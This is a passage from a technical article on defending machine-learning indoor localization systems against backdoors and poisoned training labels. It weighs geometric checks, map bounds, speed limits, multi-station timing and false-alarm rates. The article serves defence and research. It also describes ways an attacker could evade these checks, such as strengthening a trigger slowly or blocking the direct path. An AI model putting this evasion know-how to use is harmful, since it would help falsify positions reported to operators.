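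As with screening labels by geometry, the check fails when something blocks the direct path. Suppose a base station at (0, 0) locates a device at (2.5, 4.33) from its one-way signal, and the strongest remaining path bounces off a side wall 2 metres to the station's left. The angle and delay of that path give the position of the device's mirror image, (−6.5, 4.33). A correct model's position would differ from this geometric estimate by 9 metres. A map would show that the estimate lies behind the wall, but other reflections produce estimates at plausible places inside the room.

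This limit is serious because fingerprint models are most useful where the direct path is blocked. *Sec5GLoc* notes that the direct peak may be hidden in such places and that a network can instead use the whole pattern of reflections. If the operator skips the check whenever the direct path is missing, an attacker can also disable it by standing in the path.

*Sec5GLoc* gives its network the base stations' positions and the differences in arrival time along with the fingerprints, and trains it to give less weight to a station whose signal looks abnormal. Its mean error was about 0.58 metres normally and 0.81 metres under simulated attacks on the most influential station. The network was trained on clean data, and the attacks altered signals only afterwards. Poisoned training records could teach the same network to ignore the geometric information whenever the trigger is present. A geometric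 formula outside the network could not be corrupted this way because it isn't trained.

### Maps, motion and second opinions

| Check | False positions it misses | Effect of poisoned data on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Map bounds | Any position inside the permitted area | Bounds drawn around the survey labels may stretch to include the target |
| Speed limit | Nearby targets, or any target if the trigger is present from the start | A learned motion model may accept the jump as normal |
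| Several base stations | Positions that fit the measured time differences | Models trained on the same false labels may agree on the target |
| Other sensors | Errors too small for the other sensor to notice, or outside its view | Both models may report the target if one object triggers both |

Map bounds would catch both target positions that Zhao and colleagues used. The bounds should come from a floor plan so that false labels cannot change them.

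A speed limit can expose a sudden false position. If a system reports ten positions a second, a jump from 2 to 9 metres between reports implies 70 metres per second, which is impossible on foot. But if each report has an error of about 0.3 metres, a stationary device will typically seem to move 0.4 metres between reports, or 4 metres per second. Comparing reports one second apart reduces this to 0.4 metres per second and still exposes the jump. After the jump, the speed check can miss a fixed false position, which looks like a device at rest, or a constant displacement, which looks like ordinary movement. The operator should therefore keep the alarm active until something else confirms the new position. An attacker might also avoid a jump by strengthening a transmitted trigger slowly enough for the output to drift at walking speed.

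Several base stations can check a position using differences in a signal's arrival time, which do not require the device's clock to match theirs. For example, if stations are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and a device is at (3, 4), with coordinates in metres, its signal travels 5 metres to the first station and 8.06 to the second, a difference of 3.06 metres. A false output of (7, 4) swaps the two distances, so it disagrees with the measured difference by 6.1 metres. An output of (1.7, 9) gives almost exactly the right difference despite being more than 5 metres from the device, but measurements from a third station would usually reveal the error.

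An operator could instead run a separate model for each station and compare the estimated positions. This works if the trigger reaches only one station. *Sec5GLoc* points out that older defences often assume that an attacker affects only a minority of signals. A dishonest surveyor can easily break this assumption, because one false label applies to every station's measurement at that point.

A motion sensor in the device can reveal that someone is walking while the reported position stays fixed, but it can't detect when every reported position is shifted by the same amount. Cameras and lidar can measure position directly, though Bi and colleagues warn that both are open to similar physical backdoors. In the lidar experiments described earlier, the painted plate still worked against a detector that also used a camera. Two sensors with separate models give better protection, provided their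 labels also come from separate sources. If a camera supplied the labels for the radio survey, an error in the camera's calibration would appear in both sets of positions.

### A proposed reflector detector

To defend against their radar attack, Bi and colleagues propose a second model to detect metal reflectors in the heatmaps during both training and use. Because a reflector's pattern changes with the person's orientation and position, the detector would also take these as inputs. They report no results for it.

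In localization, this design is circular because the detector needs the person's position, which a backdoor falsifies. The position would have to come from the radar geometry or another sensor. Ordinary metal objects could also cause false alarms, especially since Bi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a metal credit card as the trigger.

### Detectors built for other attacks

Recent tests of defences for wireless localization mostly concern adversarial examples and false transmitters. None of the following studies reports a test on a backdoored localization model:

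| Defence | What it does | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|
| *TransGAN-Based Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) | Removes adversarial changes from Wi-Fi fingerprints | Several adversarial attacks on two public datasets |
| *Secure Indoor Localization Against Adversarial Attacks Using DCGAN* (2025) | Cleans Wi-Fi measurements before localization | Three adversarial attacks, using ordinary Wi-Fi devices |
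| *Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points* | Flags access points whose signals vary too much or shift everywhere | Several kinds of false signal strength |

In *Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems*, Huang, Gönültaş and Arnold (2022) show that a device can mislead base stations with signals that still comply with the standard. In *SENTINEL*, Gufran, Anandathirtha and Pasricha train a network on adversarial examples, which reduced mean error by up to 3.5 times under simulated attacks and 2.8 times on recordings of real rogue access points.

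The first two defences in the table learn to turn altered fingerprints back into clean ones. They might remove a faint trigger by chance, but a trigger doesn't have to resemble the adversarial changes they were trained on. If the trigger is a physical reflector, the fingerprint is also a genuine measurement, so these defences may leave it unchanged.

The access-point detector stores each new fingerprint under the position that the model predicted, then checks how much each access point's signal varies there. A backdoor with a fixed target would make it store fingerprints from all over the building under one position. The signals there would vary widely, so the detector might even flag uncompromised access points and replace their values.

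### False alarms and what to do after one

A system that reports ten positions a second produces 864,000 a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would give 864 false alarms a day for each device, or one every 100 seconds. The 1% limit used for STRIP would give 8,640. Even at the 0.1% rate, if an attacker used the trigger for one minute a day and the detector caught all 600 triggered positions, about 59% of the alarms would be false.

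Small tests cannot show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. Gao, Xu and colleagues used 2,000 clean images in each test, and even zero false alarms in 2,000 images would be consistent with a true rate of 0.15%, or about 1,300 false alarms a day. Waiting for three flags in a row would help less than it would if errors were independent, because a person blocking the direct path can affect dozens of measurements in succession. With independent errors, it would reduce 864 false alarms a day to about one every three years.

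Blending also takes computing time. Gao, Xu and colleagues needed 6.1 milliseconds for ten blends, in addition to 4.6 for the original prediction, while *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* puts STRIP's running time at more than six times the original model's. Riaño and colleagues consider their version impractical for real-time control because each of the eight blends requires a full round of planning. Localization takes much less computation. *Sec5GLoc* takes about 1 millisecond per position on an ordinary processor, so a model of that speed could process a measurement and eight blends in about 9 of the 100 milliseconds available.

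A correct alarm still leaves the system without a reliable position. Riaño and colleagues point out that a controller must choose some action at every step, so it needs a safe fallback until new observations arrive. A warehouse robot could stop or continue briefly on its motion sensors, but if it stops at every alarm, an attacker can halt it by using the trigger. The operator should also save the raw measurement behind each alarm. If a trigger is confirmed, the operator could use it to search the training data for matching records and to test whether a repair has worked.
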